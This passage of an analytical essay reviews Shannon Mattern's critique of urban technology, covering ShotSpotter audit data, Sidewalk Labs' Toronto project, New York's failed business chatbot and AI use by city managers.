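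The results were worse at a hospital in New Jersey, where loud patients and slamming cash registers kept triggering the detector. Staff made it less sensitive, and it then failed to respond to a man who was screaming and pounding on a desk. Six security officers eventually had to deal with him. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases missed incidents, and reducing both requires a better model.

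### Gunshots in New York

Mattern mentions gunshot detection only briefly, but far more evidence now exists about it than about the other two cases. ShotSpotter, a system from the California company SoundThinking, uses networks of microphones. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and the software uses the differences to calculate where the sound came from. Company staff then review the recording, with a target of under a minute, and alert the police if they think it was a gunshot.

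For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which came out in June 2024, auditors compared alerts with what officers found at the scene. They sampled July and September 2022 and then January to June 2023. Depending on the month, between 8% and 20% of alerts led to confirmed shootings. In June 2023, which the auditors examined most closely, police responded to 940 alerts. For every 100 alerts that month:

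- 13 were confirmed shootings.
- 82 were unconfirmed, because officers found no evidence either way.
- 5 were unfounded, for example because the sound was a firecracker.

Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 on each unfounded one. That is about 45 hours of work per 100 alerts if one officer attends, and twice that if two do.

An unconfirmed alert may still be a real gunshot. Police count a shooting as confirmed if they find a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness or a victim, make an arrest on the spot, or get a 911 call about it. Somebody who fires a revolver into the air and walks away may leave none of these. The share of alerts in June 2023 that were real gunshots could therefore have been anywhere from roughly 13% to 95%. The police department could narrow that range by recording what investigators find later, but it doesn't. The comptroller's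 auditors had classed only 5% of alerts as unfounded. But Brad Lander, then the comptroller, blurred the distinction between unconfirmed and false alerts in the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), saying that "false positives" sent police to car backfires and other loud noises "nearly 87 percent of the time".

The company replied that the audit focused on the wrong metrics, as Smart Cities Dive reported, and the police also reject confirmed shootings as a yardstick. But the yardstick in their contract is worse. It is

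alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed),

and the company has to reach 90%. In Manhattan in February 2022 it sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105/135, or 78%, and failed. If it had sent another 165 alerts, every one of them for a firecracker, it would have scored 270/300 and passed. Brooklyn Defenders, a public defence organisation that later obtained police data on the system, complains that the department went nine years without sharing such data with the public.

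The best argument for ShotSpotter is speed. In June 2023 officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The alert took 43 seconds to reach the police, so the advantage was 55 seconds plus however long a caller takes to dial. The police argue that callers often hesitate for minutes, and some shootings produce no call.

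Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024. *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision* (Hecke, August 2026) described two victims whom police were slow to find in areas the system had once covered. In one case, nobody called 911, and officers who had heard the shots took about five minutes to find the wounded man. Such cases make it plausible that the system sometimes saves a life, but they cannot show how often.

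In *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (2021), Doucette and colleagues compared 68 US counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect of ShotSpotter on firearm homicides. A county is much larger than the area the microphones cover, so the study could have missed a local benefit. A newer University of Chicago study critical of the technology has drawn the objection that it did not look at gunshots, according to The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026).

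Cities are still buying gunshot detection technology, or at least considering it. Buchanan (2026) reported on December 3, in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, that Phoenix had just renewed its contract despite limited data showing that the technology works. Chicago is revising its plan for a new trial, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

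### What better accuracy would fix

Mattern supports some uses of machine listening. *Urban Auscultation* describes approvingly how engineers listen to bridges for structural weakness and how sensors pick up high-frequency sounds from buried pipes, tunnels and dams. It also suggests that sensor kits could help journalists find out why warblers have left a city park. These uses are easier to defend than aggression detection. An engineer can dig up a pipe to check the result, and monitoring a pipe doesn't invade anyone's privacy.

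People also "run on biased training sets," Mattern writes, since class, race and personal history affect whether somebody hears street music or a nuisance. A biased detector might therefore still be fairer than the people who would otherwise decide when to call the police. Mattern proposes letting machines listen widely and then having people investigate locally, the same remedy as for scores.

Greater accuracy would answer part of the objection. A perfect gunshot detector would show whether the 82 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire and save officers many wasted trips, but a city would still need to find out whether arriving a minute sooner saves lives. A perfect detector of strained voices would still miss people who are quietly furious, and an audiologist told ProPublica that such "cold anger" can precede school violence. Even if a classifier identified every jackhammer, it would not show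 whether the crew was mending a burst water main, so Galt's 1930 question about whether a noise is necessary would remain open.

Accuracy makes the privacy problem worse, because a microphone that can reliably identify a speaker or a mood is a better tool for spying. Mattern argues that "sometimes it's best that we not listen at all", but gives no rule for deciding when. The design of these systems suggests basing the decision on whether a system needs to analyse voices. SONYC's team mounted its sensors 15 to 25 feet above the street so that they would not pick up intelligible conversation, which does not make them worse at detecting jackhammers. ShotSpotter needs only the sound of gunfire, although a 2019 review by New York University's Policing Project found a small possibility that somebody could use its microphones to monitor voices. An aggression detector has to analyse voices to work,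 and the microphones that ProPublica tested let administrators keep the recordings indefinitely.

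## Who controls city technology and who decides

Mattern's fullest account of private control is about Toronto, where Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs set out to plan a neighbourhood. Three levels of government had set up Waterfront Toronto to redevelop the lakefront, and in March 2017 it sought a partner for Quayside, a 12-acre industrial site. Sidewalk won the bid that year. The company opened a public workshop in June 2018, released a 1,500-page draft plan in June 2019 and abandoned the project in May 2020.

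Mattern toured the workshop in March 2019 and described it in *Post-It Note City* (Places Journal, 2020). Mattern wrote that Alphabet had the tools to "design, build, fund, power, connect, monitor, and monetize a city". A Sidewalk director told Mattern there was "no crossover" with Alphabet's other businesses. Mattern doubted that residents had much say over such a company, and thought the friendly workshop made their influence look greater than it was.

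### Comment cards and a camera

The workshop was in a former fish-processing plant full of plywood, index cards and rough models. Visitors stuck notes on a cardboard apartment, and one visitor pointed out that the corridor was too narrow for wheelchairs. At another table, they turned wooden knobs to change the density and street grid of a virtual neighbourhood, then pressed a happy or sad face.

A sensor high in one corner photographed visitors. A sign said that the company de-identified the images immediately and used them only to calibrate and check its measurements of movement. Visitors could write a question about cameras on a card, but they could not opt out of this one. *Civic Urban AI* (Hespanhol, de Lange and Verhoeff, 2026) similarly criticizes urban AI in general for turning residents into data without their consent and leaving them out of the debate.

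Mattern calls the insincere use of maps, apps and other participatory tools "mapwashing". The best evidence for it in Toronto is that visitors were commenting on kitchens while Sidewalk hoped to expand the site from 12 acres to 190. Bianca Wylie, a leading critic of the project, said some people would have reacted very differently if the company had shown them the larger area from the start. The workshop also demonstrated a new kind of electricity supply, and Mattern later learned that Sidewalk had made a major investment in the start-up behind it.

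The essay does not trace what happened to any comment, and the company published its own account of how public feedback had shaped the design. A fair test would compare that account with the issues residents cared about most. Another critic, Nabeel Ahmed, thought Sidewalk had used popular amenities such as parks to distract from data governance. If so, the company could have acted on hundreds of comments about parks without giving up anything important.

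Mattern's other examples suggest that private ownership is only part of the problem. Fernando Canteli de Castro, a former New York City planner, recalled rezoning workshops run by a public agency, where neighbours covered large maps with stickers and notes. Back at the office, the planners found "isolated ideas and anecdotes" that rarely influenced the project.

### Why Sidewalk Labs left

Sidewalk's chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, blamed the project's end on the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. He said it had become too difficult to make the 12-acre project financially viable without sacrificing core parts of the plan. Opponents credited public pressure, including the #BlockSidewalk campaign. In *Shannon Mattern on her book, A City is not a Computer* (2023), the interviewer Elliott Montpellier reads Mattern's book as saying that slow public consultation was integral to the friction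 that derailed the project.

The two explanations are compatible. The company gave up the 190 acres under political pressure, and on 31 October 2019 it agreed with Waterfront Toronto to go ahead with significant changes. A smaller site spreads the cost of new infrastructure over fewer buildings, which would have left the project less financial margin when the property market faltered. Nobody can know whether the larger version would have survived 2020.

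Some of the company's work outlasted Quayside, and a city can still buy software from a company whose neighbourhood it turned down. Ramaswami, who ran the company's urban products, concedes that "we didn't build the city of the future" but says that tools such as generative neighbourhood design have already changed how cities develop.

### Software that a city cannot open

Replica, which Sidewalk spun out as a separate company in September 2019, is one such product. It uses de-identified location data from apps, data brokers and telecom companies to model how people travel. It then assigns the modeled trips to an artificial population built from census figures, which gives planners a simulated city with no real residents. By the time of Mattern's essay, public agencies in Kansas City, Portland, Chicago and Sacramento were working with it, despite questions about where the data came from and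 how well it protected privacy.

Few cities could assemble such data themselves. Monge (2026) observes in *Cities' Organizational Superpower* that companies, such as shared-mobility platforms, increasingly collect the most valuable data about what happens in a city. A council may therefore have to buy information about its own streets on terms that prevent it from checking the source.

Mattern makes a related criticism of Palantir, the data-analysis company whose software New York's police used to merge records from different sources. Users could not inspect where the merged information had come from, which made an error in one database hard to trace. After the city ended the contract, BuzzFeed News reported in 2017, the police asked for the software's past analysis in a form that their replacement system could read. Palantir declined to supply a translation key, saying it would expose its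 intellectual property. The police still had their original records but could not easily transfer the analysis to the new system.

Sidewalk said its generative design tool for Toronto would produce "millions of comprehensive planning scenarios" and evaluate them on "key quality-of-life measures". Mattern asks whose quality of life those measures describe. Her chapter "Calculative Composition" (2020), in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, is about the ethics of automating design. Councillors cannot compare a million schemes themselves, so whoever sets the scoring rule makes most of the choice, as with Y Combinator's question about what to optimise. A city could keep more of that choice by publishing the rule and asking for the best scheme under several sets of priorities, but it would need access to the software.

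### Consultation can also block housing

Slow consultation may have helped end a project Mattern distrusted, but it can also end projects Mattern would welcome. In the interview, Montpellier pointed out that opponents of housing and transit have used community meetings to block them, and asked how communities could keep participation from reinforcing the wishes of a hostile majority.

Good evidence supports the objection. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in nearly 100 cities and towns in Massachusetts. More than 60% of the people who commented on new housing opposed it, and only about 15% supported it. The speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, to be male, to be long-standing residents and to own their homes.

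Mattern replied that cities should avoid consultants who treat participation as a checklist, work through liaisons whom residents trust, educate the public, and design the engagement with the community. She added that they should use several methods and media, since each will reach different people.

This is a reasonable answer to the Massachusetts problem, because a tenant who works evenings might answer a survey but would never attend a hearing. It barely addresses delay, though every extra round of consultation takes time, and rents may rise in the meantime. It also doesn't help the people who would live in the new flats. Most of them do not yet live in the neighbourhood and have nobody to speak for them, so even a perfectly representative meeting of current residents could vote to keep them out.

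Mattern would need a way to distinguish useful friction in Toronto from harmful friction elsewhere that doesn't depend on which projects they like. One test could be how hard a decision is to undo. A 190-acre deal that ties a district to one company's systems deserves more scrutiny than a bus lane, which a council can repaint. This test would not settle every case, because an apartment building and the effects of a housing shortage are both hard to undo.

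Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister, offers a way to hear more people in less time. Tang (2026), in *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, describes how Taiwan used a tool called Polis when ride-sharing rules divided the public:

1. Participants write short statements, and others agree, disagree or pass.
2. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes the reward for a clever insult.
3. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that win support across the groups.
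4. Those statements become proposals for discussion among the interested parties, and then for regulation.

The method is well suited to finding a compromise on taxi rules, but less useful for deciding which of two streets gets a shelter, since there may be no statement that residents of both streets would accept. Officials also still decide what happens to the proposals. Tang complains that New York's Office of Mass Engagement, which Mayor Zohran Mamdani set up in January 2026, has mainly rallied residents behind the mayor's own priorities. Mattern had a similar worry about Toronto, though that case involved a technology company.

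### What city officials hope AI will do

New York's agencies use far more software of this kind than when Mattern's book came out. A 2022 city law requires them to report tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics to make or support decisions affecting the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts 86 tools at 19 agencies in the report for 2025, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, but it is too large to dismiss on that basis.

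Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis and deputy mayor of New York, makes the financial case for AI in the same November 2026 issue of the journal. In *Union Members and Bots, Holding Hands*, Goldsmith (2026) notes that New York's budget office projects gaps totalling more than $23 billion from fiscal year 2028 to 2030. Mayors usually choose between higher taxes and fewer services. Goldsmith thinks AI and better data let them provide better services at lower cost instead, and he wants cities to reach a bargain with public-sector unions over using these tools.

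This is a serious challenge to Mattern, because a city short of money will cut something, and it may cut the libraries and maintenance crews Mattern wants to protect. Chicago's restaurant inspections improved without extra staff, but they did not get cheaper, and $23 billion is a lot to save through efficiency.

Tiffany Chu, a former chief of staff to Boston's mayor, is more cautious. In *Between Hype and Reality*, Chu (2026) argues that progress with AI is only as strong as the workers and operations beneath it. The article also reports that growing numbers of people who still qualify for benefits lose them because they missed an administrative step. AI might plausibly ease this problem. Software that flags an unsigned form has to read the form correctly and reach the person in time, but it doesn't have to model the neighbourhood or rely on a proxy for poverty.

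Tang also wants AI to help residents reach the right official. After applying for a city identity card, Tang called 311 with a question that fit none of the line's categories. The operator could only forward it as feedback, with a reply due in 14 working days. Someone at the agency already knew the answer, and Tang would use AI to find that person while leaving the job itself to people. This would make better use of local knowledge inside city government, which Mattern would probably like.

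The Harvard programme that Goldsmith directs has moved towards Mattern's position. Data-Smart City Solutions' *You Can't Build AI-Ready Cities Without Civic Infrastructure* (October 2026) describes a network of ten cities trying to build data systems and community participation together. Residents need information about a choice's costs and likely effects to weigh it well, and officials need to involve the people who will live with a system to make it trustworthy. The article says AI summaries of public comments are valuable only if residents can verify that the summaries represent their views and officials answer for what happens next. The network has two years of work ahead, so the article describes a plan rather than results.

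New York's oversight has lagged behind its adoption of software. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reported in August that the city had only partly carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations on using AI. City Comptroller Mark Levine says in *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here* (Levine, 2026) that the city would face major disruption even if AI stopped improving today.

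### New York's business chatbot

New York City's best-documented failure with AI is a chatbot it launched in September 2023 to inform business owners about city rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), when reporters tested the chatbot in 2024, it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, which city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

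The city improved some of the chatbot's answers and added warnings. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives figures for July and August 2025, when users asked more than 2,200 questions. Users rated only 70 of the answers with a thumbs up or down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors therefore reported 71% dissatisfaction. The technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25%, which is roughly 50 divided by 2,200 and counts everyone who did not rate an answer as satisfied. Neither figure measures how many users were unhappy, since people who click a rating button may be unusually annoyed or pleased.

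The office's claim of more than 95% accuracy had a similar problem, because it left some questions out of the total. When the auditors divided by all the questions asked, the rate for August came to between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also found that the chatbot refused to answer a question about waste disposal, then answered it in detail when they asked again. It could also refuse a question written in clumsy English but fully answer a tidier version, which is a serious defect in a city with so many immigrant business owners.

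Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. "Functionally unusable" is harsh for a tool that was probably right more than four times in five by then, but a business owner who follows a wrong answer can break the law. The city took the chatbot down by 4 February 2026.

Mattern's argument about unrecorded knowledge does little to explain this failure. The rules on tips and cash are written law, which a computer should be able to look up, and today's models would do much better. Mattern's concern about outside contractors fits the case more closely. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a portal that was supposed to let residents apply for all city services in one place. The technology office planned to build it in-house but lacked the staff, so it used about 50 vendors and spent more than $100 million. It paid one vendor $2.5 million under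 contracts that called for a roadmap and detailed project plans, but could not show the auditors that it had received either.

The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, arguing that the auditors had judged a flexible project by rigid standards. But it agreed that a larger in-house team would help it "build institutional knowledge and rely less on consultants". MyCity had one substantial success, an online childcare form that did not need a chatbot. The form replaced a paper process and had taken in more than 120,000 applications and renewals by June 2025.

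### When officials supervise the software

City managers, the officials who run a municipality's administration, may soon be less involved in individual decisions. For *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) interviewed eleven city managers in Quebec about imagined scenarios. The paper describes a drift towards "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise algorithmic systems instead of running them. Jieutsa's *The status quo*, also about Quebec, attributes the reliance on technology to a combination of structural factors rather than to an ideology that anyone openly defends. This supports the earlier suspicion that cities can have the problems Mattern describes even if their officials don't believe that a city is a computer.

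Eleven interviews can reveal an attitude but not how common it is. If a quarter of all managers held some view, a random sample of eleven would have about a 4% chance (0.75¹¹) of including none of them. If one in ten held it, the chance would be 31%. Even if all eleven agreed, as many as a quarter of managers elsewhere could plausibly disagree. Scenarios also show what people expect to do, which may differ from what they do at work.

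Records of actual use are much harder to get. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026) summarises an investigation by the journalist Steven Hsieh, who sent more than 120 American local governments 150 requests for the chatbot transcripts behind their policies and rules. Some refused, many never replied, and a few sent screenshots. Only Lee Spell, the manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, provided a full history. It contained 1,974 ChatGPT sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, or nearly two a day.

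Hsieh thinks the transcripts show how AI can gradually erode human judgement on important decisions. Spell is only one manager, which is not enough to show a trend, and was unusually open, so others may be more or less careful. But Spell used a free account, which no city had to buy, approve or list in a public register. Mattern's criticism of Sidewalk and Palantir concerns large contracts that a council can at least vote on, whereas a manager who asks a chatbot to draft a rule can hand over some of the same judgement without a contract.

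### Libraries, archives and community maps

As an alternative, Mattern proposes putting more of a city's knowledge under public control. They want the city's infrastructure to include libraries, archives, and networks that communities design around their own values. In the 2023 interview, Mattern pointed to Twitter's turmoil under Elon Musk as a warning about letting one owner control a platform that has become a public resource. Mattern also told academics to examine their dependence on commercial publishers and databases.

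The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project is a community-run project in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and New York. Since 2013 its activists and researchers have made more than 100 digital maps. By connecting records of evictions, property ownership and businesses, they have identified large landlords who hide behind shell companies. Palantir's work for the police was technically similar, since it also merged separate records to reveal connections. The difference is that the project publishes its maps, so tenants can use them and landlords can dispute them.

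The project's founder, Erin McElroy, warns that property companies could use published eviction data against tenants. McElroy also complains that Princeton's Eviction Lab gathered community groups' data without proper credit or payment. The activists found that dots on a map oversimplified the life stories behind them, so they added oral histories. All of this takes continual work, and a volunteer project has no guaranteed budget for it.

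Libraries cannot run systems such as traffic signals, and Mattern does not suggest that they should. Libraries can also misplace their faith in technology, and Mattern recommends Daniel Greene's *The Promise of Access*, a study based on years in libraries, for its lessons on this. Mattern works for a library organisation and so is hardly a neutral judge of what libraries can do. But archives already keep government records. If cities had to deposit the chatbot sessions behind their rules in a public archive, with private details removed, Hsieh would not have needed 150 requests to obtain one complete history.
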